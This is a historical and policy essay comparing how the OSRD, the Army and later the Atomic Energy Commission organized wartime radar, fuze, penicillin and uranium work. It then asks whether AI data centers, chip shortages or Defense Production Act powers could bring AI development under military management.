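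Growing the mold was a production problem, and the committee mostly coordinated the work. Late in 1941 it arranged meetings with the drug companies Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle, which were reluctant at first. It passed information between them, got them exemptions from antitrust rules, and worked with the War Production Board to get them equipment. The companies paid for the work themselves. The committee then collected penicillin from them and organized its testing, which eventually produced reports on more than 10,000 patients.

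When the tests went well and the military wanted penicillin for everyone, the committee stepped back. The War Production Board recruited 20 companies, and the Defense Plant Corporation helped finance their plants. Output rose from 40 million units a month in 1942 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945. One patient needed about a million units, so the monthly supply grew from enough for 40 patients to enough for about 650,000.

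Competing methods were a problem for penicillin as well as uranium. A company that built a plant to grow mold risked losing its investment if chemists found a practical way to synthesize the drug, which they did not do during the war. Some historians think this fear slowed construction. The government took on all of that risk in the uranium program by paying for every plant, but only part of it for penicillin, because drug companies had their own reasons to invest, including competition with one another.

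### The four programs compared

| | Radar | Proximity fuze | Penicillin | Uranium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Over $3 billion of equipment | 22 million fuzes | Nearly 650 billion units a month by June 1945 | $2.2 billion |
| Secrecy | High | Very high | Low | Very high |
| Existing industry | Radio and electrical companies, after training | Makers of radio tubes and batteries | Drug companies | None for enriched uranium or plutonium |
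| Customers | US Army and Navy, and Britain | US and British armies and navies | Armed forces and civilian patients | The US Army |
| Who paid for plants | Mostly existing companies, working on military orders | Mostly existing companies, working on military orders | The companies, with government help | The Army |
| Who held the research contracts at the end | OSRD | Navy for shells, OSRD for bombs and rockets | OSRD | Army, from 1943 |

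The OSRD did not pay for mass production in any of these programs. The Army and Navy bought the radar and the fuzes, and companies and other civilian agencies built the penicillin plants. The uranium factories fit this pattern, which is why Bush could plan from the start to give them to someone else. The uranium program was unusual because the Army took over the research too.

Research in other fields also moved to the armed forces, but only as the OSRD was closing. Time reported at the end of the war that the Army and Navy were becoming a new source of funding for university scientists, and that the Navy admitted to research contracts of $600,000 with MIT and $350,000 with the University of Chicago. Those contracts filled a gap that the OSRD left. In the spring of 1943 the OSRD was still growing, and its budget was more than three times the previous year's.

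### Why the uranium research moved too

The bomb had no use outside war, which helps to explain why the government paid for the plants. Drug companies put their own money into penicillin, but no company had a reason to build a uranium separation plant for itself. The lack of a civilian use is a weaker explanation for the transfer to the Army. The proximity fuze had no civilian use either, yet the OSRD kept the research on it for another year and a half, and uranium did have a possible civilian use in atomic power.

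The lack of an existing industry is a better explanation, but the difference is smaller than it looks in the table. Radar companies had to learn almost everything about the product, and nobody had made radio tubes that could survive being fired from a gun. The uranium project could draw on DuPont and other large chemical companies, but it had no finished example. The MIT staff could show a visiting engineer a radar set on the roof, Tuve could fire a shell and see whether it exploded, and doctors could treat a patient with a small batch of penicillin. All of them could check that the product worked before anyone paid for mass production.

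The uranium scientists couldn't do this, because a bomb needed kilograms of material and only a factory could make that much. The Army therefore had to design the plants while the laboratories were still working, and a new result at Columbia or Chicago could mean changing an order it had already placed. This is the strongest reason to put the research and the construction under one person, and it fits the dates. Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants in December 1942, and the Army had the research contracts by the following May. (The National Archives dates their transfer to March 31.)

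The diffusion pilot plant was not due until the middle of 1943, after the OSRD had handed the uranium work to the Army. Gross and Sampat write instead that the handover came when scientists understood fission and the pilot plants were running. Their account makes uranium look like radar, with the research finished before production began.

The fuze complicates this explanation, because Tuve also insisted that one organization had to control both development and production. He got this arrangement under an OSRD contract, with a civilian laboratory overseeing factories that worked for the Navy. So a program with unfinished research may need a single head, but that person can be a civilian.

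Part of the difference was in how the projects were led. Tuve had one product, the proximity fuze, and dealt with a single Navy officer, who worked for Bush. The uranium program had three scientific chiefs who backed rival methods, and no one to decide which method to pursue.

Scale also mattered, though this isn't apparent from the radar total. Tuve's laboratory had about 700 staff in 1944 and could control production by writing specifications, testing samples and rejecting batches that failed. Nobody could reject a diffusion plant after paying for it, so the people building the plant had a much stronger claim to direct the research. Bush was also uneasy about a laboratory taking part in the Navy's fuze contracts, and he seems unlikely to have let Columbia or Chicago supervise the Army's plants in the same way.

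### How much the comparison can prove

Radar shows that high total cost could not by itself move a program out of the OSRD, and the fuze shows the same for secrecy and purely military use. The fuze and penicillin also weaken the argument that a program had to move to get priority. The Navy gave the fuze top priority while the OSRD held the contract, and the medical committee got the drug companies their equipment through a civilian agency. The bomb had a harder time getting priority because in 1942 no service was asking for it as the Navy had asked for the fuze.

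The comparison is much weaker evidence of what did move the uranium research. Uranium differed from the other programs in several ways at once. It had no finished example to copy, its plants were enormous and could not be bought in small lots, and it had only one customer. No OSRD program had just one of these features, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. Secrecy was manageable in existing factories, but it may have mattered in combination with the new sites. Bush also had a hand in all four decisions, so they partly reflect his ideas about what a research agency should do.

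Two universities in Iowa come closest to a controlled comparison. *Mobilizing Science in the Heartland* (Goldman 2000) describes how both took on OSRD work and ended up doing production as well as research. At the State University of Iowa, physicists tested and assembled fuzes for bombs and rockets, with a target of 100 a day by June 1945. At Iowa State College, the chemist Frank Spedding's group found a cheaper way to purify uranium. The group was making about 100 pounds of the metal a week by October 1942 and had made more than two million pounds by the end of the war.

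The fuze work stayed under its OSRD contract until August 1945, when the university was told by telegram to stop. Iowa State's uranium contract went to the Army with the rest of the program, most likely because the Army was building piles that could not run without the metal and Spedding's group was one of the suppliers. Production on campus can't explain the difference, since both universities did it. Iowa State made far more, but its process was a success, and by July 1943 its chemists were teaching it to companies.

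## How much did the Army run itself, and how much stayed under contract?

When the Army took over the OSRD's uranium research in the spring of 1943, the physicists at Columbia, Chicago and Berkeley stayed on their universities' payrolls. According to the Manhattan District's history of its patent work, the District either took over an OSRD contract as it stood or ended it and wrote a new one. It also signed many more. The OSRD had 26 uranium contracts in March 1942, and by the end of 1946 the District's patent lawyers were tracking 1,390 contracts and 1,034 subcontracts.

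Those lawyers had come over from the OSRD too. They sorted the District's contracts into four kinds, from orders for standard goods to pure research, and the government claimed more of the inventions where the work involved more research. A company that sold the District an ordinary product kept whatever it invented along the way, while a laboratory with a research contract had no automatic right to its inventions. In the summer of 1942 Roosevelt had ordered the government to control as much of the project as it could through patents. Bush held those patents as director of the OSRD, even when the Army had signed the contract.

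### Companies in government plants

Groves also used contractors for the factories. According to Gosling, he and Lawrence agreed with Stone and Webster in late December 1942 that it would design and build the electromagnetic plant in Tennessee, while Lawrence's laboratory supplied experimental data. Groves then persuaded Tennessee Eastman, whose general manager had at first said the company was stretched too thin, to operate the plant. Westinghouse and other manufacturers made the equipment. Union Carbide ran the gaseous diffusion plant, and DuPont designed, built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State.

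This arrangement later became known as "government-owned, contractor-operated." The government buys the land, pays for the plant and owns what comes out of it. The contractor supplies the managers and workforce and gets back its costs plus a fee. The government can therefore change operators without losing the plant. DuPont gave up Hanford after the war, and by 1950 General Electric was running it, according to Time's *How to Make a Buck*.

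### DuPont and the one-dollar fee

DuPont was a reluctant contractor. The *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, a statement that the government, the company and the University of Chicago agreed on, describes how DuPont came to accept the job. In August and September 1942 DuPont lent chemical engineers to the Chicago laboratory, knowing only that the work had great military importance. In October it agreed to help design a small chemical plant without knowing what the plant was for.

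DuPont learned about plutonium in November, when the OSRD and the Army asked whether a full-scale plant was feasible. Its staff spent three days in Chicago and reported grave difficulties but no obviously fatal obstacle. When the government then asked the company to build the plant, DuPont suggested first comparing plutonium with the other routes to a bomb. This led to Warren Lewis's review, in which three of the five reviewers were DuPont employees. The government asked again in December, and the company repeated that it had no experience in nuclear physics, but on December 21 it signed a letter contract, a short preliminary agreement. Nine months later construction was under way and the formal contract was still unsigned. Pauling had likewise built most of his oxygen instrument for the OSRD before a formal contract was signed.

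DuPont had good reasons to hesitate. By September 1943 scientists had made about four-millionths of a pound of plutonium, and Hanford was meant to produce about a pound a day. Because the project went ahead without waiting for pilot plants, the company had to design Hanford mainly from laboratory data. If the cooling water stopped for a few seconds and the safety devices failed, a reactor could burst and spread radioactive smoke over the surrounding countryside.

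DuPont asked for protection and turned down a profit. Groves wrote in his memoir, in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example*, that DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, wanted no fee. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the fee was one dollar. The government paid all the costs, including the salaries of DuPont's staff, and took responsibility for accidents. It also set up a fund for injury claims and let DuPont control it, so that money would be available if radiation injuries appeared years later. DuPont gave up all patent rights at Hanford. It didn't let its employees sign a patent application until someone from the University of Chicago had stated that the invention belonged to them and not to Chicago. DuPont did not get its dollar until 1950 because the government took so long to close the contract.

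Universities got better terms than a one-dollar fee. Seidel (1992), in *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense*, reports that California at first charged the OSRD overhead of 50 percent on top of its costs, and that the rate fell to 30 percent in the spring of 1942. Some members of the university's governing board thought no corporation would accept so little. The payments still came to $2.5 million more than the expected costs, and the university returned about half the difference.

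In its contract, DuPont promised only to "attempt to design, construct and operate" the plant, defined as three piles of 250,000 kilowatts each. Most unusually, the contract did not specify how much plutonium the plant had to make, because nobody could say how much such piles would produce. Like the OSRD's research contracts, it paid for the attempt, and the Army could hardly have hired a company to build an untested factory on other terms.

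### What the Army decided

| | Usual OSRD research contract | DuPont's Hanford contract |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's promise | To study a problem and report | To try to design, build and run a plant |
| Payment | Costs and overhead | Costs and one dollar |
| Site | The contractor's own laboratory | Land that the government chose and bought or leased |
| Method | The contractor's choice | DuPont's proposal, with Chicago's agreement and the government's approval |
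| Scale | A few months' work, renewable | Three piles, on the Army's order |
| Security | OSRD rules, often on an open campus | Army rules on a closed site |
| Product | A report | Plutonium, which the government took over at the plant |

The number of piles is a good example of how the Army and DuPont divided decisions. DuPont first planned four, with an estimated output of 600 grams of plutonium a day. After the government told the company that the military needed plutonium in lots of 15 to 18 kilograms, DuPont calculated when one, two, three or four piles would deliver each lot. The Army's contracting officer then ordered three, accepting an estimated output of 450 grams a day, or one lot every 33 to 40 days instead of every 25 to 30.

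On technical questions the contractors kept much more influence. The switch from helium to water cooling, for example, came from problems found during the design work. Chicago had to agree to each major technical decision before DuPont acted on it, partly because DuPont did not want to be responsible for the nuclear physics. The requirement also gave the scientists a formal check on DuPont.

Groves had the final say on appointments. Seidel writes that scientists met in Chicago in September 1942 to plan a laboratory for designing the bomb, and that Lawrence told the Berkeley physicist Edwin McMillan they would make him its director. Groves preferred Oppenheimer. He asked the Military Policy Committee to suggest someone else, and when it could not, he appointed Oppenheimer. A few months earlier, the scientists who ran the program would probably have chosen the director themselves.

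### The plan to put physicists in uniform

Groves wanted Los Alamos to be a military laboratory, with its scientists commissioned as officers. Oppenheimer accepted this at first, but Gosling reports that the people he was trying to recruit objected to working as officers and doubted that a military chain of command could make scientific decisions. Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, two leading physicists at MIT's radar laboratory, were among those who refused these terms.

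Oppenheimer asked Groves and Conant for a letter he could show to recruits, and they wrote it on OSRD letterhead. *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (February 25, 1943) divided the work into two periods. During the first, which would cover experimental studies, the laboratory would be "on a strictly civilian basis," and the University of California would run it under a War Department contract much like the OSRD's usual one. The second period would involve large and dangerous experiments and would begin no earlier than January 1, 1944. The scientists and engineers would then be officers, for reasons of safety and security, but nobody who had come as a civilian would have to accept a commission.

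The letter also made Oppenheimer responsible for the scientific work and for secrecy among the civilians and their families. It put an Army commander, who reported to Groves, in charge of the site's soldiers, guards, fences and living conditions.

Bacher joined on these terms but handed in a resignation that would take effect the day the laboratory became military. Rabi stayed at MIT and worked as a consultant. January 1944 passed without the change, and the Army dropped the plan because the civilian arrangement had not caused the trouble the Army had expected.

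Groves could take land from an unwilling owner. In December 1942 the government told the boys' school at Los Alamos that it was taking over the school under the War Powers Act, and the school cancelled its Christmas holiday to finish the term by January 21. Scientists were harder to get. Seidel quotes Groves as having a "big problem in getting good people," because most physicists already had important war work and civilians were free to choose their jobs. Bacher and Rabi, for example, could turn down a commission and keep working on radar, which was also war work.

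The Army had to bargain with senior scientists, but younger men could be drafted and had less choice. In October 1943 the Army formed a Special Engineer Detachment at Los Alamos, partly to keep University of California employees whom the draft had called up. Most of its enlisted men had studied engineering or science, and by October 1945 there were 1,823 of them, according to the Manhattan District's history of the town. Many of the laboratory's technical staff therefore ended up in uniform.

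The scientists' victory was limited. They accepted censored mail and a fenced site on a remote mesa in New Mexico, and opposed only military rank inside the laboratory. Bacher's resignation may not have been why the plan was dropped. By 1944 the laboratory was working well, and Groves had little to gain from changing it.

### The part the Army ran itself

At Los Alamos the Army directly managed the town. Soldiers guarded the site and ran the power plant, the garage and the mess halls. The original plan called for about six officers and a small staff. The post's civil service staff grew from 32 in February 1943 to about 2,600 in March 1946.

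Relations between the post and the laboratory were poor. The first enlisted men had volunteered to go overseas but ended up guarding young civilians whose work they knew nothing about. Soldiers, unlike the laboratory's civilians, could not bring their families. They called the scientists "longhairs," and for a time a fence kept soldiers out of the civilian area in the evenings unless they were invited. In the spring of 1946 the Army handed most of the town's services to a private contractor, the Zia Company, which took over about 1,800 of the civil servants.

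### The civilians around Groves

Bush still chaired the Military Policy Committee, and Conant attended every meeting. To reassure recruits, Groves and Conant promised in a letter that through Conant the laboratory would have "complete access to the scientific world." Richard Tolman, a physicist and vice chairman of the NDRC, joined Conant as a scientific adviser to Groves. Groves also relied on civilians to review the work. In the spring of 1943, for example, a committee led by Warren Lewis recommended the research program for Los Alamos.

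But Groves was free to ignore advice. The S-1 Executive Committee held its last meeting in September 1943, according to Smyth. After that, the scientists' influence depended mainly on whether Groves would listen to Conant, Tolman and the laboratory directors. He usually had reason to listen, since he couldn't judge the physics himself.

Some of the scientists had wanted more central direction even before Groves arrived. In 1942 the physicist John Manley was coordinating bomb experiments at universities across the country. He had expected ordinary academic cooperation to be enough, but he told an interviewer that it took him and Oppenheimer only about a month to see that "it was just impossible to try to run a railroad that way." Compton called the meeting to plan a single laboratory on September 14, three days before Groves took charge.

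Other scientists had little reason to miss the old arrangement. In early 1943 Lawrence cancelled a Princeton group's work on separating uranium to concentrate on his own method. Robert Wilson, who led the group, recalled that it became "a research team without a problem" and that its members went to Los Alamos together.

Most of the scientists' complaints were about compartmentalization. In the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, the government agreed with DuPont and the University of Chicago that "extreme secrecy has adversely affected speed, quality and assurance of performance." This is stronger evidence than the postwar complaints, because the people responsible for the secrecy accepted the statement while the work was going on.

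University administrators knew little about the project. The regents of the University of California did not know what Los Alamos was for. Robert Underhill, their secretary, negotiated the contract believing that the project would never involve more than 250 people, but about 5,700 people lived at Los Alamos by the end of 1944.

### The return to civilian control

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, after a long argument in Congress about what kind of agency should run the project. On January 1, 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body, took over the Army's plants and laboratories. *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes its struggle with the armed forces in 1947 and 1948 over who should keep the finished weapons.

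The contractors were eager to leave, but the commission wanted to keep them. The University of California's contract was due to end within months of the war's end. Colonel Nichols, the District Engineer, told the university to finish by March 1946, but the debate in Congress kept delaying its exit. That year the university's president, Robert Sproul, said he would be very happy to "get rid of bomb making, plutonium, and New Mexico" (Pelfrey 2018, *History's Coils*). The commission's general manager asked the university to stay for one more year, and then for longer. Lawrence, who wanted the commission to pay for a new accelerator, helped persuade Sproul and the regents. The university went on running Los Alamos for almost sixty years without competition. In 1973 the laboratory's reports still carried the number of the Army's wartime contract.

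The commission also kept the Army's way of running factories. In 1950 it hired DuPont to build a plant for the hydrogen bomb. Time reported that, as at Hanford, the government would pay all the costs and get all the patents, and DuPont would be paid one dollar.

### Which limit the project reached in 1942

The contracts continued when the Army took over from the OSRD and when the Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army. The University of California's agreement for Los Alamos began under a letter from the OSRD, became an Army contract in April 1943 and passed to the commission in 1947. Contracting itself does not appear to have failed in 1942, since the Army did not have to hire its own chemists and plant operators, and the commission later wanted DuPont back.

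The OSRD's kind of contract failed for the plants, and Manley's experience suggests that it was becoming a problem even for research. But the OSRD already had a remedy for research, which was to gather the scientists in one laboratory under a single contract, as it had done for radar at MIT. It had no comparable remedy for a plant like Hanford, where somebody had to decide how many piles to build and accept the risk of an explosion.

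Contractors controlled less of the project than the number of contracts suggests. DuPont did manage the work at Hanford. But at Los Alamos, Seidel argues, the University of California handled purchasing and personnel and never meaningfully directed the laboratory. Its contract mainly gave the scientists an employer they were willing to work for, while Groves and Oppenheimer ran the laboratory. The government could therefore contract out work and still keep almost any degree of control over it.

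By 1942 the project had outgrown research contracts from a civilian agency that did not build plants. The commission's record after 1947 is only weak evidence that another civilian agency could have built the plants during the war, because the commission inherited working plants and companies that knew how to run them.

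## Could data centers or a chip shortage bring AI development under military management?

Training and running the most capable AI models takes data centers, buildings full of specialized chips that can use as much electricity as a city. They are the closest thing in AI to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Bush turned to the Army because his agency did not build factories and no company had a reason to build these plants. Several companies have their own reasons to build data centers, and are spending far more on them than the Manhattan District spent on its plants, even relative to the size of the economy.

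### Capital spending then and now

The bomb project took 0.4 percent of US output in its peak year, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The report gives the peak year as 1946, which looks like a mistake. It also says the project took 1 percent of federal spending that year, and both percentages can be right only if federal spending was about 40 percent of output. Federal spending was that high in 1945 but had dropped to about a quarter of output by 1946.

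For 2026, Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had told investors by the end of October. Together they expected to put $720–740 billion into buildings and equipment during the year. In the first three quarters US output ran at annual rates of $31.9 trillion, $32.6 trillion and $33.0 trillion, according to Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, which averages $32.5 trillion. (The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) revised third-quarter growth upward, but by too little to matter here.) The arithmetic is short:

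- $720 billion ÷ $32.5 trillion = 2.2 percent, and $740 billion gives 2.3 percent.
- 0.4 percent × $32.5 trillion = $130 billion, which is what a project as large as the Manhattan Project would cost in a year today.

| Spender | Planned for 2026 | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 0.7 percent |
| Google | $195–205 billion | 0.6 percent |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | 0.5 percent |
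| Meta | $135–145 billion | 0.4 percent |
| All four | $720–740 billion | 2.2–2.3 percent |
| Manhattan Project, for comparison | Peak year | 0.4 percent |

Together, the four companies are spending about five and a half times the bomb project's peak share, and each alone at least matches it.

The comparison makes AI look somewhat larger than it is. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud computing business accounted for only about 65 percent of its capital spending in the third quarter. Some of the data centers are abroad. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) notes that much of the AI investment was spent on imported goods, so it added less to US output than its size suggests. But the total leaves out Oracle, SpaceX and other companies that build large data centers. More than four-fifths of the spending would have to be excluded for the share to fall to the Manhattan Project's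 level.

Data centers are also less tied to particular research results than the uranium plants were. The Army had to commit to K-25 before anyone had a working barrier. A company can fill one hall of a data center with chips, start using them and then decide whether to build the next. The same chips can train one model this month and a quite different one the next, so a change in the research rarely requires rebuilding the data center. In this respect data centers are more like radar, which the OSRD never had to give up.

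The 1942 reason no longer applies in its original form. It could apply again if companies could no longer pay for the work, if they needed something only the government could supply, or if the country wanted a project larger than any of them would fund.

### If private money ran out

It is easy to imagine the companies running short of money. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' free cash flow, the money left over after running costs and investment, came to $62.4 billion in the year to September, down 70 percent from a year earlier. It was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter. Google had also committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Fitzgerald still thought the four would probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, because all of them were telling investors to expect higher spending.

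He wrote that just before AI shares fell sharply. 24/7 Wall St. reported that chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November, and Reuters attributed the sell-off partly to worries about financing and about returns on AI spending. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, had already warned that growth depended so heavily on AI that the economy was vulnerable to a collapse.

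A financial collapse in the AI industry would not obviously bring in the military. The data centers would still exist, and buyers would get them cheaply from bankrupt owners. Chips would be easier to find, so there would be less pressure on the government to decide who gets them first, though more pressure to provide public money. The government could also lend money or take shares without running the companies. In August 2025 it acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel and did not ask for a board seat.

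The government would also find it very hard to replace the private money. A program on the Manhattan Project's scale, at $130 billion a year, would cover less than a fifth of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. Covering all of it would take nearly three-quarters of a military budget of about $1 trillion. Groves could draw on the Corps of Engineers' construction funds for the first year and a half, but no Pentagon fund today is large enough to use that way.

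In a narrower, more plausible case, a developer whose models the armed forces depend on might run out of money, and the government might step in to keep it working or to stop a foreign buyer from acquiring it. That would be a reason for the government to own the company, but whether an officer should direct its research would be a separate decision.

### Power and land

In Tennessee and Washington State, the Army took land from people who did not want to sell. Data center companies can usually buy their sites, but they lack electricity. A large power plant or transmission line needs permits, and by 2025 the main makers of gas turbines were quoting delivery dates several years away. Construction workers are scarce too, according to widespread reports that Baker cites. Baker also notes that prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter.

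The federal government has begun to help, mostly by providing land. In July 2025 the Energy Department picked four of its own sites for private data centers, including Oak Ridge and South Carolina's Savannah River site, where DuPont built the hydrogen bomb plant. Companies are to own what they build on this government land, whereas at Hanford the government owned the factory and a company ran it. In October 2025 the Air Force offered land on five of its bases for data centers.

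The Energy Secretary, who heads a civilian department, also has an emergency power over electricity under the Federal Power Act, and used it in May 2025 to keep a Michigan coal plant open past its closing date. If companies could get enough electricity only on military bases, the Pentagon would gain some influence over them and could, for example, ask for a share of their computing as rent. But a landlord doesn't normally direct its tenants' work, and companies can still build elsewhere.

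### A project too large for companies

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in computing, Berg and Ho (July 2025) worked out what the government could do if it paid for a project itself. They defined an AI Manhattan Project as one that the US government starts, that brings together private computing resources, and that takes about as large a share of national output as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon program did at its peak. They assumed plentiful money and political support and asked what the physical limits would be.

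The Manhattan Project's 0.4 percent came to about $122 billion a year. For Apollo they used 0.8 percent, or $244 billion. (The Congressional Research Service puts Apollo at only 0.4 percent, because it counts the moon program alone, while Berg and Ho count all of NASA.) They then made these assumptions:

- The government spends $244 billion a year for three years, and 80 percent of it goes on hardware.
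- A dollar buys hardware that performs 22 billion operations a second, and this improves by 30 percent a year.
- The project uses all its chips for a single training run of 100 days, at 40 percent of their full speed.

A training run is the long calculation that sets the values inside a model, and its size is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations. On these assumptions the run would reach about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. As a check, Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's sales and assumed the project would get most of the chips. That gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. They settled on an estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest run known when they wrote.

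Such a run would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Plants over 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. Berg and Ho thought that 8.8 gigawatts of gas plants already planned for 2027 could cover the need if the government put the plants near one another and gave their equipment orders priority. This is the least certain step, because putting most of a year's new gas plants in one area would take them from the places that had ordered them. Berg and Ho also warned that very large runs need months of preparatory experiments, which more money can't shorten much.

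The plan's budget is no longer exceptional. Even the larger figure, $244 billion a year, is about a third of what four companies planned to invest in 2026. The estimate also relied on pooling computing power. Berg and Ho calculated that putting the available computing under one organization would multiply the largest project's share four or five times, even with no extra power, and bring progress forward by about a year. Rival companies are unlikely to do that voluntarily, and antitrust law would make it risky to try. Pooling is therefore the part of the plan that would be hardest to carry out without the government.

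It is much less clear that anyone needs a run of that size. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used considerably less. The project that Berg and Ho described would be about 2,000 times larger. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the 10²⁶ figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter there points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

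At Berg and Ho's prices, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy roughly $700 million of chips for 100 days, about a thousandth of the four companies' planned spending for 2026. By contrast, the gaseous diffusion plant alone took more than a third of the December 1942 budget. A single company can easily afford a training run of this size, and the rest of the four companies' spending goes to experiments, serving customers and future capacity.

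Computing still matters despite Anthropic's disclosure. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, says that computing is still an important foundation for AI research, but that many recent gains came from better algorithms. He adds that progress may speed up as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow. If he is right, managing the biggest data centers would be a poor way to manage AI development. The Army could control plutonium by controlling Hanford because nobody else in the country could make it, whereas a good algorithm could run in many data centers.

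### What the Genesis Mission runs

President Trump's order of November 24, 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, set up a government AI project that it called comparable "in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." The order gave the job to the Energy Department, the civilian department that inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories. The project aims to use AI to speed up scientific research in fields that include fusion, materials and biology.

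Under the order, the department is building a platform that connects the national laboratories' supercomputers, their scientific data, AI models trained on those data, and laboratories where robots run experiments. The department chooses the scientific problems, controls who may use the data and sets the security rules. It has sole charge of the classified data from nuclear weapons research, which no company could collect for itself.

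Companies supply much of the rest by agreement. In December 2025 the department announced that 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI, had signed memorandums of understanding, which are statements of intent to cooperate. Nvidia and Oracle had already agreed to build a supercomputer with 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, under a cost-sharing partnership. The laboratories can use frontier models as finished products, but the Genesis Mission does not direct what OpenAI or Anthropic train next.

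Private contractors also manage 16 of the department's 17 national laboratories, an arrangement that goes back to the University of California's contract for Los Alamos. The government therefore runs even its own part largely through contracts.

The Genesis Mission's budget is far smaller than the comparison with the Manhattan Project implies. The Energy Department's first round of funding for it, in December 2025, was about $320 million, while matching the Manhattan Project's share of national output would cost around $130 billion a year. The mission resembles the OSRD's contracts far more than it does the Manhattan District. It does give the department some machines, staff and security rules that a larger government project could build on, but the department is civilian.

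### How priority orders work

The Defense Production Act of 1950 succeeded the wartime laws behind the District's AAA ratings. Under Title I, the President can require companies to fill national defense orders before others. The Commerce Department runs the system for industrial goods, which has two ratings, DX and DO. DX orders go before DO orders, and both go before unrated ones.

An agency writes the rating and a delivery date on its order. The supplier normally has to accept the order, rearrange its schedule to meet the date and pass the rating on to its own parts suppliers. If this delays another customer's order, the Act protects the supplier from a claim for damages.

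Most of this is routine, since the Pentagon puts a DO rating on nearly all its contracts, including those for electronics. Civilian departments can use the system too, because the Act's definition of national defense covers energy, emergencies and critical infrastructure. Berg and Ho note that the government invoked the Act more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic. In January 2001 Presidents Clinton and Bush used it to make gas suppliers keep selling to a nearly bankrupt California utility.

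For power equipment and frontier AI, the best-known uses have relied on other powers in the Act. In June 2022 President Biden invoked its authority to pay for new production capacity for electrical transformers, which does not move any buyer up the queue. His October 2023 order used the Act's information-gathering authority to require companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Most of the Claude models of 2026 would have fallen below its threshold, and McCandlish says that since June Anthropic has supported a threshold of 10²⁵ for regulation. The Pentagon's 2026 threat to use the Act against Anthropic concerned access to a model, not a shortage.

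If the government wanted chips quickly, a priority rating would probably work better for AI than it did for uranium. In 1942 the orders ahead of the bomb were for landing craft and aircraft, and the Joint Chiefs defended them. Most of the orders ahead of a government data center today are commercial and carry no rating, so Nvidia would have to fill a rated government order first. The same would apply to gas turbines if the government could show that a data center's power supply counted as national defense.

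The Act has limits that matter for a takeover. Its priority power does not cover employment contracts, so the government can use it to obtain a company's chips but not its researchers' labor. The researchers could resign, just as physicists could refuse to join Los Alamos. Congress let the Act's requisition powers lapse in 1953, though Berg and Ho write that the government could use the Act to requisition power plants. A section of the military draft law does let the President take possession of a plant whose owner refuses an order for the armed forces. The government can hold that power in reserve as a threat, but it has no reason to use it against a company that complies.

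### A war over Taiwan

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design, and most of its advanced factories are in Taiwan. In 2025 it began making Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona, but it still sent them to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Most of the memory comes from South Korea. A Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan would stop most new chips from reaching American data centers within weeks, and factories elsewhere would need years to make up the loss.

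A rated order has no legal force in Taiwan. It could put the government first in line at Nvidia, but Nvidia would have very few chips to deliver. The Manhattan District got around a similar shortage of copper by borrowing silver from the Treasury, but there is no comparable stockpile of AI chips. The only large reserve would be the chips already running in data centers. Google expects its servers to last about six years, so those chips would stay useful for some time, but the stock would shrink and age.

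Washington would then have to decide who got the computing time. The Defense Production Act also lets the President allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, and computing time is arguably a service. To control a civilian market this way, he must find that the supply is scarce and essential to defense, and that he cannot otherwise meet defense needs without seriously disrupting that market. He could easily make both findings during a war over Taiwan.

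If a chip shortage were the only problem, a civilian agency could handle it by allocating computing, without the Army running anything. In the Second World War, the civilian War Production Board divided up steel and copper, and thousands of private companies decided what to do with them. A similar agency could tell each cloud company to reserve a certain amount of computing for defense work and leave the rest to ordinary customers, without getting involved in how anyone trained a model.

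The case for a single manager arises if the government wants to pool chips. Berg and Ho expect a war over Taiwan to reduce Nvidia's supplies, but think it might also increase the incentive to press on with a national project. China would lose less because it already makes many of its own chips, though weaker ones. With no new chips coming, the quickest way to train a much bigger model would be to combine several rivals' data centers. Somebody would then have to choose whose methods to use, whose staff to put in charge and which of the other companies' projects to stop. In the summer of 1942, nobody had the authority to settle much smaller questions of this kind between Lawrence and Compton.

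In wartime the Pentagon would have a strong claim to decide who gets chips first, because missiles, aircraft and intelligence systems would compete for the same supply. Patterson could put the bomb ahead of landing craft because his own department had ordered the landing craft. A civilian official would have a harder time putting AI training ahead of missile guidance.

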